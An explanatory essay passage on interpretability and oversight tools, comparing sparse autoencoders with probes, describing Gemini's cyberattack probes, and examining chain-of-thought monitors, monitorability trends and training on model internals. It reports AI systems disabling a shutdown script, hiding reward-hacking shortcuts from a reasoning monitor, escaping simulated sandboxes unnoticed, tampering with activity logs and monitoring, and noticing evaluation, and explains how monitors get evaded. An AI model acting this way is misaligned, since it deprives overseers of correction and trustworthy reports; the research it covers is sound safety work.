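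An SAE tries to undo this. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds x from that list. The SAEs that DeepMind released for Gemma have between about 16,000 and a million features. Training reduces

error = (distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

where λ sets how much the SAE should sacrifice accuracy to use fewer features. If this works, a request for bomb-making instructions might activate a feature for explosives, another for instructions and only a few more. Researchers can then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

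Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. They mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed the activations with a given number of features. They steadily improved on this measure without finding out whether the features had become more useful.

Developers train both tools by gradient descent, and neither tool changes the model under study. Both are therefore separate learned monitors that fit into the training pipeline to the same degree, so pipeline fit cannot explain any difference in their adoption.

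### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They expected the SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data. An ordinary "dense" probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features seemed less likely to do this.

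The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a character. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. This gave 4,046 training examples, plus 1,014 more of the same kind for checking the results. Another 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

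Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the first two sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they matched the dense probe on familiar data but did worse on the out-of-distribution examples, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The size of that difference is less clear, because Smith and colleagues call it distinct in their summary but say in the detailed results that five or more features "largely" closed the gap.

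The SAEs might have lost because they were trained on general text rather than chatbot conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well. The researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. This barely changed the probe's score on in-distribution examples, but lowered it on the out-of-distribution set by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs that had the extra training. The reconstructions seem to lack information that the probe needed.

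The SAEs did help prepare the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the SAEs.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing, both for removing dangerous knowledge from a model and for steering its behaviour by adjusting its activations. The team was also unsure how to interpret its own test. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts, but "harmful intent" may also be too vague to express with a few concepts, in which case even a perfect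 SAE could lose the comparison.

### A wider test with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They looked for an SAE advantage in four difficult situations: few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

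Their main evaluation imitates someone choosing a tool for a practical job. This person tries five standard methods, including the kind of probe DeepMind used, and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. The researchers then measure the chosen method on separate test data. They repeat the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAEs offer something the other methods lack, the average test score should rise.

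With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of yes answers from 5% to 95%. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings, although they scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks.

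Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with one standard probe on data with wrong labels or distribution shifts, where a validation set is a poor guide for choosing between probes. The standard probe did better on average when they flipped up to half the training labels. It also usually did better on eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

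They also looked for cases where human-readable features help. One SAE feature exposed bad labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but researchers could make similar discoveries by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts it scored highest. DeepMind's question-mark discovery is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs, since a simpler method might have found the same problem.

The two projects are not independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. This overlap probably did not bias the projects against SAEs, because both researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs and chose situations where they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

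### Whether detection is a fair test of a discovery tool

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments do not test the quality of an SAE. Even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts would produce better detectors only if detectors work better when they rely on a few concepts, and that may be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

Another reader of DeepMind's results thought the test was unfair because an SAE works from an imperfect copy of the activations. This reader also pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from a benchmark's. If a model treats violent fiction as harmful but the people labelling the data do not, an SAE that captured the model's concept would lose points on the benchmark, although it might better predict when the model will refuse a request.

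A member of the DeepMind team replied that a tool justified on practical grounds should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team would have been satisfied if the SAEs had come close to the dense probe, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no available data can separate good behaviour from bad. A model might tell users what it believes is true, or what they already think. When the user is right, both habits produce the same answer, so labels from such examples cannot show which one the model has learned. Someone who could read the model's features might be able to tell. Another participant doubted that this problem would often arise if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. In Marks's own demonstration,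 which removed the influence of gender from a system that guesses people's professions, the simple alternative of deleting gendered words also worked well.

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to measure discovery as well as detection. In one such exercise, which Marks helped run, a simple search through the training data did well, so SAEs weren't clearly better there either.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The pair is trained with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned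 model. Anthropic also used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Marks and Kantamneni both worked on the paper, and Kantamneni had also led the study of 113 datasets. They still aimed to discover things without labels, but they changed the method. Both parts of the new tool start as copies of the model under study, and developers train them much as they train chatbots. This supports the fit hypothesis a little, because a tool that makes fuller use of the training pipeline took over a job intended for SAEs. But the tool also did better than the alternatives in a test, so its quality could equally explain its success.

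SAEs have lost priority, especially at DeepMind, but researchers have not abandoned them. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include new SAE work from its fellowship programme.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would focus on problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe. For each problem, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, try the simplest methods first, and develop something new only if those fail. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, because it taught them little about what SAEs could do.

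The team describes an experiment whose results it could explain without interpretability tools. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

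Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude has taken unwanted actions against real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

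Critics worry that this approach will deprive basic research of resources. They argue that scientists usually cannot predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to justify their work by its practical results. The DeepMind team accepts that the critics might be right. But it thinks that too many interpretability researchers already follow their curiosity, and that a regular check, ideally after about two weeks, stops them from spending months on an unproductive idea.

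A two-week check favours what Fujimura called do-able problems. It would probably not have saved neural network research in the 1970s, because the missing training method took years to find and prove useful. But the old approach also favoured do-able work, since anyone with a public model could train an SAE, improve its reconstruction score and publish the result. The new rules at least require researchers to show that a score is connected to something useful.

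### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argued that explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards is likely to fail because networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

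Hendrycks also pointed to interpretability's poor record. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that its output barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In 2023 DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of one language model that handled a particular task, but the explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks counted the SAE results as another failure.

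He prefers to start from patterns across many neurons and use them to detect or change a model's behaviour, an approach he helped to develop. Linear probes work in a similar way, so he would have expected DeepMind's result. But his argument is mainly about complete explanations. Investigators who discover that a model suspects it is being tested have learned something important, even if they can't explain the rest of the network.

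### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret, but in 2026 several groups questioned that belief. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with SAE features. If so, researchers may be able to trace how a model reaches an answer without first training a second network.

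In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. The most famous confusing neuron, in an early image recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). Other neurons seem to start by detecting one thing and later detect related things. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

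Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern networks. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff below which researchers ignore weak activations.

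Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion in Anthropic's fellowship programme by studying what neurons do as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

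Some researchers doubt that this makes large models easy to understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Even if each neuron is readable, a larger model also gives people far more neurons to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons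 needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

If Cammarata is right, researchers replaced a tool that needs no training with one that does because they misunderstood what they saw. That is roughly the pattern the fit hypothesis predicts, but the reason was probably not convenience, since looking directly at neurons in 2023 was easier than training an SAE. Most neurons looked meaningless with the tools available then. Neurons became more attractive once AI agents could run many experiments on them, much as neural networks did once researchers had graphics chips.

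In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more useful in helping an investigator find hidden behaviour in a model, a task for which there may be no labels.

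### Probes in Gemini

Google used probes because, according to Kramár and colleagues, current training methods cannot make a model refuse harmful requests reliably enough. A second language model could check every request, but one as capable as the first might double the cost of running the service. They estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same check.

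They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because a security expert asking how a past attack worked may use the same words as an attacker. Long inputs were even harder to handle. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so an attacker can hide a short request in a large amount of ordinary code.

A probe that averages its scores over the text can miss a few harmful tokens in a long prompt. Suppose that ten harmful tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens, which looks harmful, but −0.95 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which looks harmless.

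Looking only for the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. A million-token prompt contains 100,000 separate stretches of ten tokens. If each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the whole prompt would have a 63% chance of at least one. One design that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

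The selected design takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and then uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with alternatives, including an earlier design called an "attention probe", which takes a weighted average over the whole text. The "rewritten attacks" in the table are harmful requests that another model turned into stories.

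| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
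| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The simplest kind of probe had been almost perfect in DeepMind's 2025 test, but here it missed nearly every long attack. The selected probe was much better, though it still missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. Some of these failures are hard to see in the overall error, because the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. They did so because attacks are rare and a product that keeps blocking innocent customers would be unacceptable.

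The best results came from combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. The language model decides only when the score falls in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is much too large to be due to chance.

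Kramár and colleagues chose their probe partly for convenience. The probe trained on long prompts had the lowest overall error in the comparison. But the activations for these prompts did not fit into the memory of Google's chips, so the team needed complicated software to move data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much. The team left long prompts out of their other training data partly to avoid this infrastructure burden. The selected probe's overall error was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher than that of the probe trained on long prompts.

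Training on short prompts took little compute, which also let an automated system try about 2,500 probe designs. One of them, trained only on short prompts, reached an overall error of 2.5%. A search of that size would have taken far more compute with long prompts. The convenient method received more development, which helped it catch up with the inconvenient one. This is a small example of the feedback in Arthur's model.

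### Whether the tests favoured tools that fit

DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority after they did worse in tests, even though they are trained with gradients, ran on the same chips as probes, and had the attention of many researchers. Probes stayed in use, although they don't change the model's weights unless a developer uses their scores as rewards. This counts against a strong version of the fit hypothesis, in which only techniques that supply a training signal last. Accuracy and low running costs explain the outcome better, though the Gemini team's reluctance to train on long prompts shows that convenience still matters when developers choose between tools of similar quality.

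The choice of tests may also have helped probes. A test of harmful-intent detection needs labelled examples and a numerical score, and a developer needs the same things to train a probe. Gradient steps can then improve the probe on almost exactly what the test measures. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so any success at detecting harm is a by-product. If researchers test oversight tools mainly on problems with plenty of labels, tools that learn from labels will tend to do better.

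This advantage does not make the result wrong. Developers need to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and have labelled examples of them, so it is fair to favour the tool that detects them best. DeepMind's researchers had also expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, where a probe's training should have helped it less. But the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody has yet identified, because nobody can label examples of them. Exercises in which investigators search for hidden flaws provide better evidence about those failures, but they have included far fewer direct comparisons of SAEs and probes.

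## Experiments that put an oversight tool into the training signal

A developer could turn a monitor, such as one of Google's probes, into a training signal by using its score as a reward. If the fit hypothesis is right, developers should be keen to do this. But they mostly choose not to do it with monitors that read a model's written reasoning, even though it would be easy, because they expect that training would ruin the monitors.

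### How training can ruin a monitor

Suppose a model writes programs and gets a score of 1 when a program passes its tests. It can try to solve the problem properly, which works 60% of the time, or take a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. A monitor reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and flags 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there, 10% of those not mentioned, and no honest work. The developer subtracts 1 from the score of every flagged answer.

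| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem properly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0.9 |

The penalty discourages shortcuts that the model mentions, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores better than honest work, so training makes it more common. Honest work would score better only if the monitor caught more than 40% of unmentioned shortcuts, or if the penalty were more than four times as large. A real monitor also flags some honest work, so a very large penalty would punish that too.

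The monitor's readings then become misleading. Suppose the model took 40 shortcuts per 100 tasks before the penalty and mentioned 36 of them, and the monitor flagged about 33. After training, it takes 50 and mentions only 5, and the monitor flags 9. Detected shortcuts have fallen by almost three-quarters, although the model is taking more of them.

This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because gradient steps strengthen whatever answers scored well, and some of those were shortcuts the monitor missed.

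If the developer uses the same monitor only to alert staff, its readings don't directly affect the weights. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the alerts stop may still end up selecting a model that the monitor can't read, though more slowly. But a few manual adjustments put far less pressure on the monitor than thousands of automatic updates.

### Written reasoning and the Gemini 4 Argon penalty

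Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) described this as an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. They also acknowledged that such monitors, like every other known oversight method, miss some misbehaviour.

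The monitor can be an ordinary language model with instructions about what to look for. It needs no access to activations, and its verdict is easy to turn into a number, so adding it to the reward takes little engineering. OpenAI argued in a 2025 paper that training against written reasoning leads models to obscure it, as a participant recalls in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 essay by a Google DeepMind researcher.

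More recently, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. The run contributed to no production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

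The 61% fall exaggerates how much open discussion of shortcuts declined. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model apparently still acknowledged most of its shortcuts but used fewer of the words that Google was counting. The calculation is rough because it combines different measures, but a developer who relied on the word count alone would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

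The penalty is a likely cause, because hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in a similar run after Google hid the reasoning. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, and Google analysed the run only afterwards. The effect is still in the direction the theory predicts, and Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

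### Why developers keep reasoning monitors out of training

The accident is also evidence that reasoning monitors fit easily into training pipelines, since a developer can use one as a training signal by mistake. Google nevertheless tries to avoid training on them.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar approach to OpenAI's internal AI agents. Monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI runs this system on every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It separately discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. OpenAI can therefore monitor training as it happens without the monitors contributing to the reward.

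This is a counterexample to the fit hypothesis, under which a closer fit with training helps a technique survive. Developers could easily move this technique into the training signal, but they accept some inconvenience to keep it outside because they think training on it would make it less effective.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that reasoning monitors are convenient in other ways. The reasoning is a by-product of training that developers already do to make models more capable, and the monitor is a language model they already have. It is less clear whether developers would keep an outside check that needed its own expensive equipment. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks fit is irrelevant, but a defender who makes it gives up the stronger claim that supplying a training signal keeps a technique from being abandoned.

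The norm against training on reasoning is also recent, and developers have not always followed it. A commenter on the DeepMind researcher's essay says that Anthropic originally optimised against the chain of thought, and that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a safety specification, does so too. The commenter adds that OpenAI never showed that this avoids obscured reasoning, but offers no evidence for any of these claims.

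Developers can also make reasoning less useful for monitoring without training against a monitor. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) cited a report in The Information that OpenAI was exploring a technique in which models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. If developers adopt such techniques because they make models more capable or cheaper to run, reasoning monitors might disappear even though they had worked well. That would be closer to what the fit hypothesis predicts, because a change in the pipeline would have removed the visible reasoning that the monitors depend on.

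### Monitors that weaken without being trained against

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. The outlook for reasoning monitors seemed good, because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble keeping incriminating remarks out of it.

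By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured this kind of control and how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the control. Models that predict text better after pretraining also tend to reason better without writing anything down, and some changes to a network's design improve this ability too. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

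The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI systems might become harder. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reported that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

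According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

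Another test used a monitor that saw only a model's actions, not its reasoning. Researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so less often, at 32%. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

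Models also seem to take being watched into account. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. When OpenAI told agents about a monitor in its own tests, they wrote noticeably less reasoning.

But monitoring still works. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity records and weaken internal monitoring, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

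The decline is also uneven. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Some changes that look recent may therefore have happened earlier, before anyone could measure them.

These results weaken the counterexample. Keeping a monitor out of the reward prevents one kind of damage, but training for other purposes can still make the monitor less accurate. If developers stop relying on reasoning monitors in a few years, this decline in accuracy could be enough to explain why. Researchers would then have to find out whether developers could have slowed the decline but decided that doing so was too inconvenient.

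### Features as Rewards

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that using a model's internals in training can work if developers do it carefully. Its main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact, in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026).

Hallucinations are hard to train against because it would cost too much to have a capable language model use web search to check every claim made during reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues instead trained probes to predict the fact-checking model's verdict from the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. This can work because a model's activations may contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model states it confidently.

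Gemma first answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the factual claims from the answers and checked them with web searches. Its verdicts were used as labels to train two monitoring probes, one that finds claims in a text and one that estimates the probability that a claim is false.

When the second probe rates a claim as likely to be false, the system asks Gemma in a separate exchange to keep, retract or correct the claim. For example, if Gemma gave the wrong birth year for a scientist, it could withdraw the date and say it is unsure, or give a different one. Gemini graded many such responses, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict those grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.

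These last two probes supply part of the reward. The model being trained, called the student, writes a retraction or correction. A frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never change, then processes that text, and the relevant probe scores the copy's activations. The original Gemma also scores the text for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward is the product of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. The researchers trained the student this way for 360 steps.

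The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, which prevents one kind of cheating. If it read the student's own activations, training might change them until a bad correction scored well, without improving the text. With a frozen copy, the student can change its score only by writing something different. It might still find wording that the probe wrongly scores highly, just as a model can exploit the reward model in RLHF. The scores for legibility and relevance lower the reward for strange wording, and a probe, being much simpler than a large reward model, has fewer ways to go wrong.

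### What the 58% drop includes

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training accounts for only part of this. Of every 100 false claims by the original Gemma, about 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made later errors less likely. The remaining 13 were false claims that Gemma made and then successfully retracted or corrected. To get the full 58%, Gemma had to write 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim, and the probes helped choose the best one.

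With the same monitoring system, the untrained Gemma hallucinated about 31% less when it corrected itself during an answer. The trained model also had a 31% reduction when the system kept its corrections separate from the answer. The experiment shows that probes can be useful as a training signal, but using them as an outside monitor was enough to achieve more than half of the total reduction.

The training doesn't seem to have done much harm. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within one percentage point of the original's, although it lost two points on a test of general knowledge. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9% of the time.

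The strongest argument for the method is its low running cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes only approximate this fact-checker, but using the fact-checker itself for so much training would have been impractical.

Gemini also graded the final results, with much the same instructions it had used to label the training data. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes could learn that error and the evaluation would count the error as a success. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

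Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, emphasises that the probes still worked after training. The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or those of the frozen copy. This is encouraging, because one might expect training against a probe to make it useless. However, Prasad and colleagues tested this with only one training run, and using the frozen copy had already removed the most direct pressure on the trained model's activations. The monitoring probes, which detect false claims, caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, even though the model was never trained against them. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the reward probes with more training.

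Hallucination is also a fairly favourable case for training against a probe. A model's activations often already contain the information it needs to be more accurate, so learning to use that information may be easier than learning to fool the probe. This might not be true when a shortcut earns a high reward, as in the programming tests example.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more ambitious plan than using probes as rewards. Goodfire proposes to examine what each training example would teach a model and to let the model learn only the intended lessons.

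In the essay's example, training a model on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate makes it better at maths and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to divide the proposed change to the model into parts, some related to maths and others to pirate speech. Deleting the pirate parts eventually fails because the model learns the same style another way. Goodfire says it has other algorithms that avoid this problem, and describes their common principle as "not fighting backprop". The developer tries to give training an easier route to the desired behaviour instead of blocking the route it would otherwise take.

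Goodfire accepts that simply training a model to lower a probe's reading tends to break the probe, but argues that researchers shouldn't reject the whole approach just because the simplest version fails. It also says its plan is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because the plan aims to put more computation into training rather than write human knowledge into the network. If the plan works, interpretability would fit much more closely into the training pipeline. It would also have a commercial use, because developers want models that learn the right things from fewer examples.

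### The dispute over held-out checks

Many safety researchers object to this plan because they want to keep interpretability tools out of training, so that the tools' readings remain independent evidence. Researchers already keep test data out of training for the same reason, since a network's high score on photographs it saw during training is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. A held-out probe would pass 10% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

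(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%.

Now suppose the developer used the probe in training, and a deceptive model has become 90% likely to pass. If training did not make deception rarer, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive only from 20% to 19%. If training reduced the initial chance to 5%, the chance after a pass is just under 5%. The probe provides almost no evidence in either case, but in the second the model is much more likely to be honest than it would have been without the training.

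The developer can't tell these two cases apart with the probe it trained against, which is the main reason to keep some oversight tools out of training. One commenter on the DeepMind researcher's essay writes that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its internals. If they train on the internals too and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have made the internals harder to read.

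The DeepMind researcher, who published the essay in February 2026, defends research on training on models' internals without claiming that developers should use the results. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want, and the researcher sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Using internals might also make it easier to specify some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not because someone is watching. Experiments can settle whether training on internals breaks the checks.

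Interpretability also includes many tools, and training against one may leave others intact. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one might still work. Goodfire similarly suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. Two probes that read the same activations might both stop working if training changed how the model represents deception.

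The researcher is more worried about methods that keep updating the probe during training. To evade a fixed probe, a model may only need to move the information to where that probe can't detect it, and developers could then train a new probe to find it. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps, they put pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. One commenter doubts this, arguing that the model might keep moving the information in ways a new probe could still detect. Nobody in the discussion cites an experiment that settles the question.

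The researcher also thinks that no lie detector based on model internals is trustworthy yet, and that detecting misuse is the only important job for which people have clearly shown internals to be useful. Damaging today's tools would therefore be a smaller loss, but supporters of held-out checks are mainly concerned about the tools developers may need later.

### A "massive pain" or a few days

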